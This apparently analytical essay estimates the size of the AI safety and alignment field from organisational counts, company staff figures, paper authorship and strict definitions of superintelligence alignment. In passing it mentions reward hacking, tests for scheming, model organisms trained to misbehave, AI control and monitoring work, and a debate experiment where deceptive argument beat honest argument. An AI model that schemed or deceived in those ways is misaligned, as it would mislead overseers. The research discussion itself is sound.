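The best evidence on Google DeepMind comes from the team itself. In August 2024, a reader of the team's research update asked how many people worked on AGI alignment and frontier safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks, and frontier safety deals with the severe risks of the company's most capable models.) A co-author replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The range excluded people working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness.

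According to the same update, the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That is about 90% in total (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90), so the team would have had about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, which fits McAleese's estimate of 20 for that year.

McAleese's estimate of 30 for September 2025 is probably too low, and the reader who suggested 40 or more was probably closer. Thirty is the lowest number the team member would defend for 13 months earlier, and the team was still recruiting in between. Its early 2025 hiring notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, called people by far the team's biggest resource bottleneck.

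There is no comparable figure for 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's projects in detail but gives no headcount. Shah and Farquhar write that their team did much of the company's frontier safety work in 2024, but that by 2026 a "huge number of teams across Google" shared it. Counting only the AGI Safety and Alignment Team in both years would therefore cover a smaller part of the work in 2026.

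Counting every team that does some of this work would instead overstate the total. Gavin Leech, posting as g-leech (2025), outlined the company's structure with frontier safety as its own branch, beside AGI safety and Gemini safety. The frontier safety branch includes control research, but also refusal training and banning accounts, and few people would call banning accounts alignment research.

Farquhar and Shah (2026) say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their team focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does. McAleese defines safety work similarly, so their team is a reasonable unit for his count.

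### Why does OpenAI have 15 people or 200?

OpenAI's safety staff can't plausibly have grown from 15 to 200 in eight months, so most of the gap must come from what the two figures cover. Kolter listed these groups:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team handles the company's preparedness framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks.
- The alignment team helps to train models to "align with human values".
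- The model policy team develops OpenAI's model specification.
- Other teams work on investigations.

McAleese's definition would clearly cover some of the alignment team. It might also cover people who build evaluations for severe risks, because he counts evaluators at METR and the AI Security Institute as technical. His technical table would probably exclude investigators and most policy writers. The Shallow Review would include more of the 200, since it treats safeguards and model specifications as technical agendas.

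Olson's count probably has a scope similar to Kolter's, because Mentat also gives about 200 for OpenAI. But the agreement doesn't confirm either number, since both could have come from the company.

Changes to OpenAI's teams make it hard to track a narrower group over time. The company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and then its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The Next Web (2026) describes the Mission Alignment team as Superalignment's successor and reports that OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months. But Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research, so a count by team name would overstate the loss.

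In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Those departures are compatible with a large safety staff in 2026, because OpenAI could lose specialists in long-term risks while hiring people to work on guardrails and evaluations. A count of only those specialists would then fall while a count of all safety staff rose.

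In a July 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese as vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. If safety and other researchers now move more easily between projects, it will be even harder to tell from their job titles how they spend their time.

### Engineers who do some alignment work

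All the company figures are meant to count people whose main job is safety, so they leave out other employees who sometimes work on it.

The new Deep Alignment area of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team studies how training shapes a model's behaviour and works with the Gemini teams to put the results into production. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team also worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring for AI agents that the company uses internally. An engineer on a Gemini or security team may spend a few weeks on such a project and the rest of the year on something else.

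Small shares of time add up in a large company. If 500 engineers each spent 10% of their time on alignment, they would contribute 50 FTEs, more than McAleese estimates for any AI company. The 500 and 10% are invented, because the companies don't publish how their engineers divide their time. People also disagree about whether work on current models counts as alignment.

### Can author lists show the size of a team?

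Papers name their authors, so they are a convenient source when a company doesn't publish a staff list. McAleese may have relied on them heavily for his estimate of 30 people at Google DeepMind. He gave the company's research agenda as an example of his evidence, and the published agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has 30 authors. He may have simply counted them, or the match could be a coincidence.

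A longer list of papers gives a different number. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* names the authors of 14 of the company's safety outputs, including the agenda. Five authors appear under two forms of their name, such as "Alex Turner" and "Alexander Matt Turner". After merging these, there are 47 people:

| Rule for counting | People |
|---|---|
| Authors of the research agenda | 30 |
| Authors of at least two of the 14 outputs | 25 |
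| Authors of any of the 14 outputs | 47 |

The results are close to the 30 to 50 that the team member gave for 2024, but the lists may not identify the right people. The agenda's author list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, who is unlikely to do safety research full-time, but not Josh Engels or Callum McDougall, who both appear on at least two of the interpretability outputs. Counting only people with two or more outputs would remove some occasional contributors, but it would also remove Tom Everitt and Mary Phuong, who each appear once.

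Counting outside collaborators can make the total much too high. Shah and Farquhar say their team advised more than 70 pieces of external work in two years. If each had three authors from elsewhere and nobody appeared twice, counting everyone who shared a paper with a Google DeepMind researcher would add 210 people. Checking the affiliation printed on each paper would remove most of them, but affiliations on older papers may be out of date. Farquhar and Shah say many former members of their team have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, so a count that uses old papers could include some people twice.

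Author lists also leave out people whose work is unpublished. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight group (other researchers call this work scalable oversight) works mostly on debate experiments that it hasn't published yet. The safety team doesn't publish most of its work on mitigations either.

This gap is probably growing. In December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that its main difficulty had become getting known safety measures into Gemini. The team increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and had less need for those who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Author lists could therefore be shorter in 2026 than in 2025 even if the team had grown.

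Shah's interview also suggests that the September 2025 figures for the other companies may have gone out of date faster, because Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

### Replacing 85 people with 373

Three of the four companies in Olson's count are in McAleese's technical table, with 85 FTEs between them. Putting Olson's number in their place shows how much the company figures could matter:

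604 − 85 + 373 = 892

The total rises by 48%, and the companies' share rises from 14% to 42%. Most of the increase comes from OpenAI, which accounts for 185 of the 288 extra people if it has 200 of the 373.

If xAI has two or three people, about 170 would remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with McAleese's 70. Some of that difference is plausible, because Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and McAleese's 40 people there would average only about three per team.

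The total of 892 is only an illustration, because it combines a broad count for four companies with a narrow one for everyone else. Olson's "safety-oriented roles" may include policy staff and people who deal with the misuse of products, while the other 519 FTEs come from McAleese's list of technical safety organisations. A consistent count under the broad definition would have to include people in similar roles at every other technology company. McAleese also lists non-technical staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately, so adding 892 to his non-technical total could count some of them twice. Olson's figure is also about six months newer and includes a company that McAleese's table doesn't.

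A closer comparison would use only the share of the 373 who meet McAleese's definition. If that share is p, the total is 519 + 373p:

| Share of the 373 who meet the definition | Technical total |
|---|---|
| 23% | 604 |
| 50% | 706 |
| 75% | 799 |
| 100% | 892 |

Nobody appears to have published this share. A breakdown of OpenAI's 200 by team would narrow the range far more than a better count of Google DeepMind's team, since raising DeepMind's entry from 30 to 50 adds only 20 people.

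## How many are missed in universities and elsewhere?

McAleese's 2025 table has rows for the AI companies, but many university researchers who work on the same problems don't appear in it. Ben, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued in a comment on the count that the total was really "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". He thought the number of people working on AI safety was much larger.

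Organisational counts miss people because they start with a search for AI safety organisations, which finds the groups that use those words. A machine learning professor whose students all study reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted) may have a web page that mentions only reinforcement learning. Ben said he could attest to such cases in academia, his own area, and expected the same elsewhere. He also pointed out that counts can be too high because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but he expected this error to be smaller.

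McAleese agreed, and gave as an example of someone the count misses a person who calls themselves a language model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. Ben replied that he also meant researchers who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label. These researchers affect the total more, because each adds a whole FTE and would be included even if only full-time researchers counted.

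In his reply to that comment, McAleese explained how he had found the organisations and estimated their staff, but he didn't address these researchers. The corrected table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no "other" row, and the post doesn't include the rules Ben had asked for on what counts as AI safety. Readers therefore can't tell whether McAleese rejected university programmes in "responsible AI", such as the one at Carnegie Mellon that Ben mentioned, or never came across them.

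The corrected table also still lists 10 FTEs for Ben's own centre, which he estimated at about 18. Changing that row would raise the total from 604 to 612. If all 14 university groups and centres in the table were too low by the same proportion, their 125 FTEs would become 225 and the total would be 704. However, one row is weak evidence about the other 13, and the correction would still leave out groups that aren't in the table.

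### Chinese groups

Ben also found that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups, such as one in Beijing with both "AI safety" and "superalignment" in its web address. The search probably missed that group, since its omission can't be explained by how it labels its work.

The technical table lists only one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2% of the active total. The non-technical table lists four Chinese organisations, with 35 of about 500 FTEs, or about 7%.

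Publications suggest a much larger Chinese share. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that 12% of the AI safety articles in ETO's research database had authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 30% at American and 18% at European ones. The database leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so 12% may be too low. Among the most-cited 10% of safety articles, the Chinese share was 18% and the American share 44%.

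ETO also counts safety articles by institution. Between 2019 and 2024, Tsinghua University had 145, Carnegie Mellon 126, Stanford 93 and UC Berkeley 87. McAleese's table lists Stanford and Berkeley but not Tsinghua or Carnegie Mellon.

If 12% of technical FTEs were in China and McAleese's figures for everywhere else were right, China would have about 81 FTEs instead of 10, and the total would rise from 604 to 675. This is only a rough indication of the gap, because an article with one Chinese author may have five authors elsewhere, and because ETO wrote its own definition of safety after finding no accepted standard for what belongs in the field. CSET staff tested the definition by labelling articles over several rounds.

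### Leech's estimate for academia

Gavin Leech's 2020 *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to estimate that contribution without listing groups. It started with everyone in the relevant part of academia and then estimated how much of their work bears on safety.

He first estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then defined four shares:

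- C is the share of AI work that improves capabilities.
- S is the share that is about the safety of present systems, which he called short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of much more advanced AI.

The share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety is then:

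SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities research that happens to help safety. Leech's standard example is robustness, since a system that breaks when its inputs are noisy is less useful and less safe. The second term covers research that is directly about safety. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the relevant field.

Leech called none of the shares obvious. With illustrative values of 90% for C, 2% for S, and 10% for both CS and SL, the calculation is:

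SR = (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.009 + 0.002 = 1.1%

Applying this to Leech's 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives 924 to 1,133 people. More than four fifths of them come from the first term, so most of the people counted would be trying to make AI more capable.

Finally, Leech discounted this adjacent academic work for relevance, assuming that a unit of it was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem. He described this discount as deliberately harsh. In the table, C and S are fixed, and the two overlap shares vary by five percentage points in each direction.

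| CS and SL (each) | Relevant share of AI work | People | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 273–335 | 55–67 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 924–1,133 | 185–227 |
| 15% | 2.3% | 1,953–2,395 | 391–479 |

The result changes by a factor of seven, although few people could confidently say whether an overlap is 5% or 15%. Each extra percentage point of relevant work adds 840 to 1,030 people before the discount, which is more than McAleese's technical count for 2025.

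The discount is even harder to estimate. A commenter named Vojta asked how much less useful research is when its author isn't thinking about the long-term risk, and said the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. In the middle row, a 10% discount leaves 832 to 1,020 people and a 98% discount leaves 18 to 23. Another commenter guessed that the dedicated safety groups did about 70% of the work by value, and thought this implied a discount well above 80%.

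The discount doesn't belong in a count of FTEs, because it measures usefulness rather than working time. The undiscounted figure is the one to compare with McAleese's 604, though it isn't quite in FTEs, since many of the academics also teach.

Leech acknowledged most of these problems. He was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not in any particular number, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs. He also noted that the model treats all universities as equally good places for safety work, which they aren't, and that intellectual impact doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people.

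Relevance also varies within a subject. Leech considered transparency research the clearest overlap between capabilities, present safety and long-term alignment, but a commenter who worked on medical AI thought more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems was of very little use for understanding how models work internally. If so, this large and fashionable subject could include only a few relevant researchers.

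Adding Leech's figure to an organisational count also requires care, because he counted university centres devoted to safety, such as Ben's, with the safety organisations rather than in his academic figure. He thought perhaps a third of the organisations' work took place at universities. Anyone who estimated the academic share from all safety papers would include those centres, and would have to remove the 125 university FTEs from McAleese's table before adding the two numbers.

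*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of authors in five AI subfields rose from 2015 to a peak in 2023. Leech's 2020 estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 is therefore probably too low for today, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

Leech's estimate also leaves out industry. He cited a report suggesting that companies produced about 10% as many AI research papers as academia. The commenter on medical AI objected that Leech had missed how much safety work happens in commercial settings. The commenter's team was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics and had to build further models to catch unusual scans. He expected every large company that deploys AI to face similar robustness problems. Few engineers doing this work would appear in a count by organisation or author, or say they work on alignment.

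### Counting authors

Leech suggested that someone could improve on his guess at the size of the field by collecting author names from preprints. Counting the people who write safety papers replaces the guessed shares with a search, which can find anyone who publishes, whatever their job title or department.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms ranged from narrow ones such as "corrigibility", "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem" to broad ones such as "autonomous systems". They then used a language model to remove matching papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

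Roytburg and Miller classified papers by which search terms they matched. They called a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms, and an author "pure safety" if all of that author's papers were.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

About 87% of the 9,634 safety authors have only one paper in the collection. Some are students starting their careers, and others helped with a single project and then went back to other work.

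The count of 1,233 regular authors is probably too low to measure the field, because a single paper that matches an ethics term moves its author to the mixed column, and people who write more papers are more likely to have one. A researcher with nine papers on reward hacking and one that mentions fairness would be counted as mixed. Between 1,233 and 3,561 people therefore published at least two papers with some safety content, and the upper figure includes many who mainly work on ethics.

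The collection also leaves out preprints, journals, company reports and the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. Much of the work by companies, nonprofits and independent researchers appears only in those places or on forums. An author count therefore misses many of the people McAleese's list covers best, but it is most complete for university researchers, whom the list covers least well.

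Some of these authors may already be in an organisational count. The makers of an online tracker of safety papers, who also used a language model to classify them, could link only about 600 of some 2,300 papers to a known safety organisation or funder. They call this a lower bound because they checked a fixed list of organisations against only the first page and part of the acknowledgements of each paper. Even so, it supports Ben's point that much safety research happens outside those organisations. The share of working time spent outside them may be less than three quarters, because Google DeepMind and other companies leave much of their safety work unpublished.

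In early 2024 McAleese suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes work shifting from universities to companies and well-funded nonprofits. Both could be true at different times, or of different kinds of safety research.

The nearest figures for authors by country come from AI bias, a neighbouring field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 distinct authors in the United States, 241 in China, 183 in the United Kingdom and 148 in Germany. Few of them would count as alignment researchers, because McAleese's definition of safety excludes algorithmic bias. The proportions between countries can't be applied to safety research either, since China had about 15 bias papers for every 100 American ones (60 to 389), whereas ETO's shares for safety articles work out at 40 for every 100.

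### Why authors outnumber FTEs

An author count adds up everyone who published at any time in the period, while an FTE count measures the work under way at one time. Somebody who wrote a paper in 2020 and left research the next year is still one of the 9,634. To convert authors into FTEs, an estimator needs to know how long each one worked on safety:

average FTEs = authors × years of full-time work per author ÷ years in the period

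Suppose that each author with one paper spent three months of full-time work on it, and that each author with two or more papers did a year and a half of safety work in total. Over six years, the pure safety authors would come to:

- one paper: 8,401 × 0.25 ÷ 6 ≈ 350 FTEs
- two or more papers: 1,233 × 1.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 308 FTEs

The total is about 658 FTEs, or roughly one for every 15 authors. The three months per single paper and the year and a half are both assumptions. Changing the first to six weeks would lower the total to 483, and changing it to six months would raise it to 1,008.

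Under those assumptions, 658 is close to McAleese's 604 by coincidence, and the two figures cover largely different people. The 658 is an average for 2020 to 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature, finds that the number of safety publications has been growing since 2016, so the figure for 2025 should be higher than the average.

Some researchers divide each paper among its authors so that a paper with ten authors doesn't count ten times. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) does this for institutions, using papers on language models and generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. An institution with two of a paper's ten authors gets 0.2 of the paper. This method counts papers, so to estimate the number of people, you would still need to know roughly how much work a paper takes. It also gives a student who ran every experiment the same credit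 as a colleague who commented on the draft.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

The most widely repeated figure above 1,000 comes from 80,000 Hours. Its current guide to power-seeking AI, by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, dates from July 2025, according to the audio version. The passage on numbers must have been revised later, because it cites McAleese's count from September 2025.

80,000 Hours suggests that McAleese's 1,100 might be an undercount because, as Ben also said, it covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The guide estimates, without giving a calculation, that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks now", not all of whom focus on power-seeking AI.

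This estimate, like the similar figure in the organisation's more general guide, isn't limited to technical work. It replaces a figure of 1,100 that already included both technical researchers and people in governance, policy and advocacy, and "major AI risks" includes dangers other than misalignment. If the total were 3,000 and the technical share were about 55%, as in McAleese's count, there would be about 1,600 technical people, an unknown number of whom would work on problems other than alignment. Todd makes the stronger claim that thousands of people work on misalignment alone, but the estimates that might support it are unpublished.

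The qualifications can disappear when others repeat the number. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* cites the 80,000 Hours guide for the claim that about 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety research. The guide doesn't give that range, use the words "full-time", or restrict the figure to research. In 2026, an automated check on the wiki by a language model rated the citation only partly supported because the claim omitted the guide's remark about power-seeking AI. The check didn't mention the other changes.

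McAleese's own "few thousand" is the minimum he thinks the field needs, not an estimate of its present size. Using figures from ChatGPT, he compared AI safety with projects such as the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000).

The other totals above 1,000 differ mainly in what they include:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | McAleese's FTEs for 2025, technical and non-technical |
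| 1,200 | Hilton's 400 people in direct work plus 800 in support roles |
| 1,142–2,872 | The Shallow Review's agendas added together, with some people counted several times |
| 2,000–2,500 | Fellows expected in 2026, including policy fellows, most of them for a few months |
| 2,000–3,500 | Longterm Wiki's version of the 80,000 Hours estimate |
| A few thousand | 80,000 Hours' estimate for all major AI risks, in any kind of role |
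| 9,634 | Roytburg and Miller's safety-only authors over six years |

Only 80,000 Hours tries to include people missing from a list of safety organisations, and its estimate is the only one given without a method.

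## How many remain if only work on aligning superintelligence counts?

While broad definitions produce totals above 1,000, a stricter definition of alignment can shrink the field to a few dozen people. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, a LessWrong post of 12 June, claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. (The second name is a forum username.) They meant work on making superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people, share human values or follow human instructions. They listed everyone they knew of who did this:

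- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano
- "probably" Sequent, a nonprofit announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, namely its agent foundations work and some of its work on debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley

They classed much of the remaining work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations of what can go wrong. They thought research on understanding misalignment "maybe should partially count". They also accepted that some work on making current models behave well might help align superintelligence.

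The authors later changed the title to "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the original unnecessarily provocative. They said they had written the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that much of the field worked on the problem directly. They didn't mean to criticize everyone else, and neither of them works on alignment. They kept the list but weren't confident about which entries belonged on it.

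In the same edit, they wrote that much or perhaps all other safety work also aims, less directly, at a future with aligned superintelligence. Their definition therefore differs from McAleese's and Hilton's, which depend on a researcher's purpose. If nearly everyone has the same ultimate purpose, the size of a strict count depends on what "directly" means.

### "A few hundred people"

The most detailed reply in the comments on *PSA* put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred. The commenter agreed that this was fewer than people might think, but said it was far from "almost nobody". The estimate came without a calculation. The work that the commenter considered important for more powerful systems included:

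- scalable supervision, another name for scalable oversight
- the science of generalisation, such as whether a model trained to be honest in some situations is honest in others
- mechanistic interpretability
- behavioural red-teaming

The commenter thought ARC's theoretical work was some of the most promising on methods that would keep working however capable AI became, and that machine learning researchers and policymakers underrated such work. But they called it a "huge mistake" to conclude that the more incremental research doesn't help.

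### Will methods for current models still work?

Much of the dispute is about whether research on today's models will carry over to superintelligence. The commenter argued that many researchers now hope to align systems slightly more capable than people and then improve their methods as AI advances. On this view, a better way to supervise a current model is a step towards supervising its successors. But the commenter also saw a real chance that these methods would fail if AI began to improve very quickly.

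Geoffrey Irving, Sequent's co-founder and chief scientist, is more pessimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a sudden change when models pass human level, because people will no longer be able to check reliably what they are rewarding. As an example of poor generalisation, he described Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepted that more capable models may generalise better, but he didn't think developers should rely on it.

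Irving summarised the AI companies' plan for superintelligence as character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. He thought the plan could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. A strict count therefore leaves out most of what the companies expect to use.

Nobody can settle this disagreement until someone builds a superintelligence, so nobody can yet count the people whose work in 2026 will help to align one. An estimator can only record what people are working on and state which kinds of work are included.

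### Is measuring misalignment part of alignment?

Discovering that a model deceives its users doesn't make the model honest. The commenter who estimated a few hundred people accepted some distinction between detecting misalignment and building aligned systems, but thought it confrontational to tell people who work on detection that they weren't working on alignment. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, the commenter might even recommend building model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem.

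Someone else proposed calling such work "meta-alignment", and gave as examples Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability research and much of the work at Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Anthropic. These groups hope to produce tools and knowledge that will help with alignment, but don't have a specific plan for solving it. Counting this work separately would let readers include it or leave it out.

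### Should the word name only the hardest case?

Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. One person in the thread, explaining the reasoning behind the list without fully endorsing it, said "alignment" should perhaps be reserved for AI at or above human level. Another recommended a more specific term because people naturally also ask whether existing models are aligned.

A method for aligning superintelligence could aim to work at any level of capability, or only for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second aim might be much easier to achieve, and it could be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. Researchers who agree about all the evidence could still produce different counts if they have different aims in mind.

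The new title removes part of this confusion, but someone who repeats only the original title could easily compare "almost nobody" with McAleese's 604 technical FTEs as if both described the same field.

### Why include debate but not interpretability?

Several people objected that the list was inconsistent. One asked why ARC's theoretical work, which they described as an ambitious and speculative version of interpretability, should count when research that builds on current interpretability methods doesn't. They added that people who make deployed models more honest also learn about scalable oversight, although they don't publish what they learn. The list seemed to them to exclude any researcher who had contact with frontier models.

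The reply was that people who aim to align current systems will tend to choose methods that depend on the model being weak, because those bring the quickest results. That is a reason to suspect such work, but it doesn't explain why debate is on the list. Another commenter argued that debate clearly can't scale indefinitely and only produces a training signal, which isn't enough to align a model without further assumptions or techniques.

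Irving has worked on debate for years, and one of his examples supports the objection. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there must be one, so the judge heard a plausible case with no rebuttal. Irving said that there was still no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could fail in the same way.

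No test has therefore shown that debate scales better than the excluded methods. The list probably includes debate because researchers designed it for systems that people can't supervise without help. That is a reasonable criterion, but it would also include some of the scalable oversight research at other companies.

### Ten organisations under three definitions

The effect of the definition is easiest to see with the organisations and staff numbers held fixed. The table below takes ten organisations from McAleese's 2025 count, with his FTEs, and applies three rules:

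- The strict rule follows Nguyen and peterbarnett's list. It also includes CORAL, a small theory group that someone there put forward in the comments.
- The middle rule adds organisations that mainly do the kinds of research named in the "few hundred" reply.
- The broad rule includes everything McAleese counts as technical safety, such as control and capability evaluations.

| Organisation | Strict | Middle | Broad |
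|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CORAL | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Apollo Research | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| AI Security Institute | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| METR | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Redwood Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 139 | 230 |

These sums are illustrations, not estimates of the field. The broad total is 14 times the strict one, although both cover the same organisations at the same time.

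The strict total depends mostly on how many of Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs count. McAleese doesn't divide them by type of work, so the table's total is based on the assumption that a third of them work on debate and agent foundations. The total would be 6 if none of them did and 36 if all of them did.

The middle total depends on how each organisation is classified. It includes Apollo Research because its tests for scheming are a form of behavioural red-teaming. Classifying them as measurement would lower the total to 120. The table leaves out the AI Security Institute because it is an evaluator. Including all 50 of its FTEs would raise the total to 189.

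The middle rule's share for these ten organisations is 60%. If the same share applied to all 604 of McAleese's technical FTEs, about 365 people would qualify. That fits the commenter's "few hundred", but the match is weak evidence because the ten organisations aren't a random sample.

A strict count of the whole field would also have to include the scattered individuals. The Shallow Review's figures for theory agendas, which omit agent foundations, add up to 14 to 73 FTEs, so a strict total in the dozens seems plausible for 2025. People from Geodesic Research and AE Studio also proposed their own organisations in the comments. Small omissions matter at this scale, as adding Geodesic's 4 FTEs would raise the strict total in the table by a quarter.

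### One new organisation

Sequent, now called Resolution, could change a strict count more than any of these corrections, because at its launch it aimed to have 40 to 80 FTEs in two years. It brings together researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, hoping that at least one will give people good reason to trust a superintelligent system before they train it.

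*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* says the nonprofit changed its name about two weeks after launch because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. A list built from pages written at different times could count the nonprofit twice or include the startup by mistake. In *Import AI 461*, Clark described the 40 to 80 FTEs as "fulltime employees", which changes the unit.

Resolution doesn't appear to have published its current headcount, but public pages list at least 13 people. Seven are founders, five are on the agent foundations team that Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, and one is David Africa, a research scientist. The true number is probably higher, because the launch announcement also mentioned other, unnamed researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute. The agent foundations team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon.

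Resolution may reach its target early. Effective Altruism's *Operations Staff*, a job listing for Resolution, describes it as growing to more than 60 staff in six months. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The number of researchers can't be estimated directly from the size of the grant, because Resolution also plans to spend heavily on AI systems that automate part of the research.

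Adding Resolution to the ten organisations has very different effects under the strict and broad rules:

| People at Resolution | Strict total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 230 |
| 13 (those named) | 29 | 239 |
| 40 | 56 | 266 |
| 80 | 96 | 306 |

Counting 40 people at Resolution would make the strict total three and a half times as large but raise the broad total by only 16%. Counting 80 would make the strict total six times as large and the broad total a third higher.

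The broad totals rise by four fewer people because Irving, Africa and two other founders came from the AI Security Institute, whose 50 FTEs probably already included them. The table assumes nobody else moves from the ten organisations. Each additional move would add one to the strict total without changing the broad one, so a strict count could grow quickly even if the field gained few people.

The table also makes the doubtful assumption that everyone at Resolution meets the strict definition. The launch announcement advertised engineering, operations and security roles as well as research ones. Even some of the researchers are hard to classify. MATS's *David Demitri Africa* lists his areas as evaluations, misalignment science, alignment training and interpretability, which the strict rule mostly excludes at other organisations. But he studies the character and motivations of AI systems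 "in ways that scale to superintelligence". A count by organisation would include him because Resolution is on the list, but leave out someone doing similar work at Anthropic.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. They want to design systems with safety guarantees that remain meaningful as AI becomes superintelligent, and they describe evaluations, interpretability, alignment training and control as complementary work. Nguyen and peterbarnett separated work on aligning superintelligence from other safety work in nearly the same way, so a strict count made after June 2026 would probably have to include RESI as well as Resolution.
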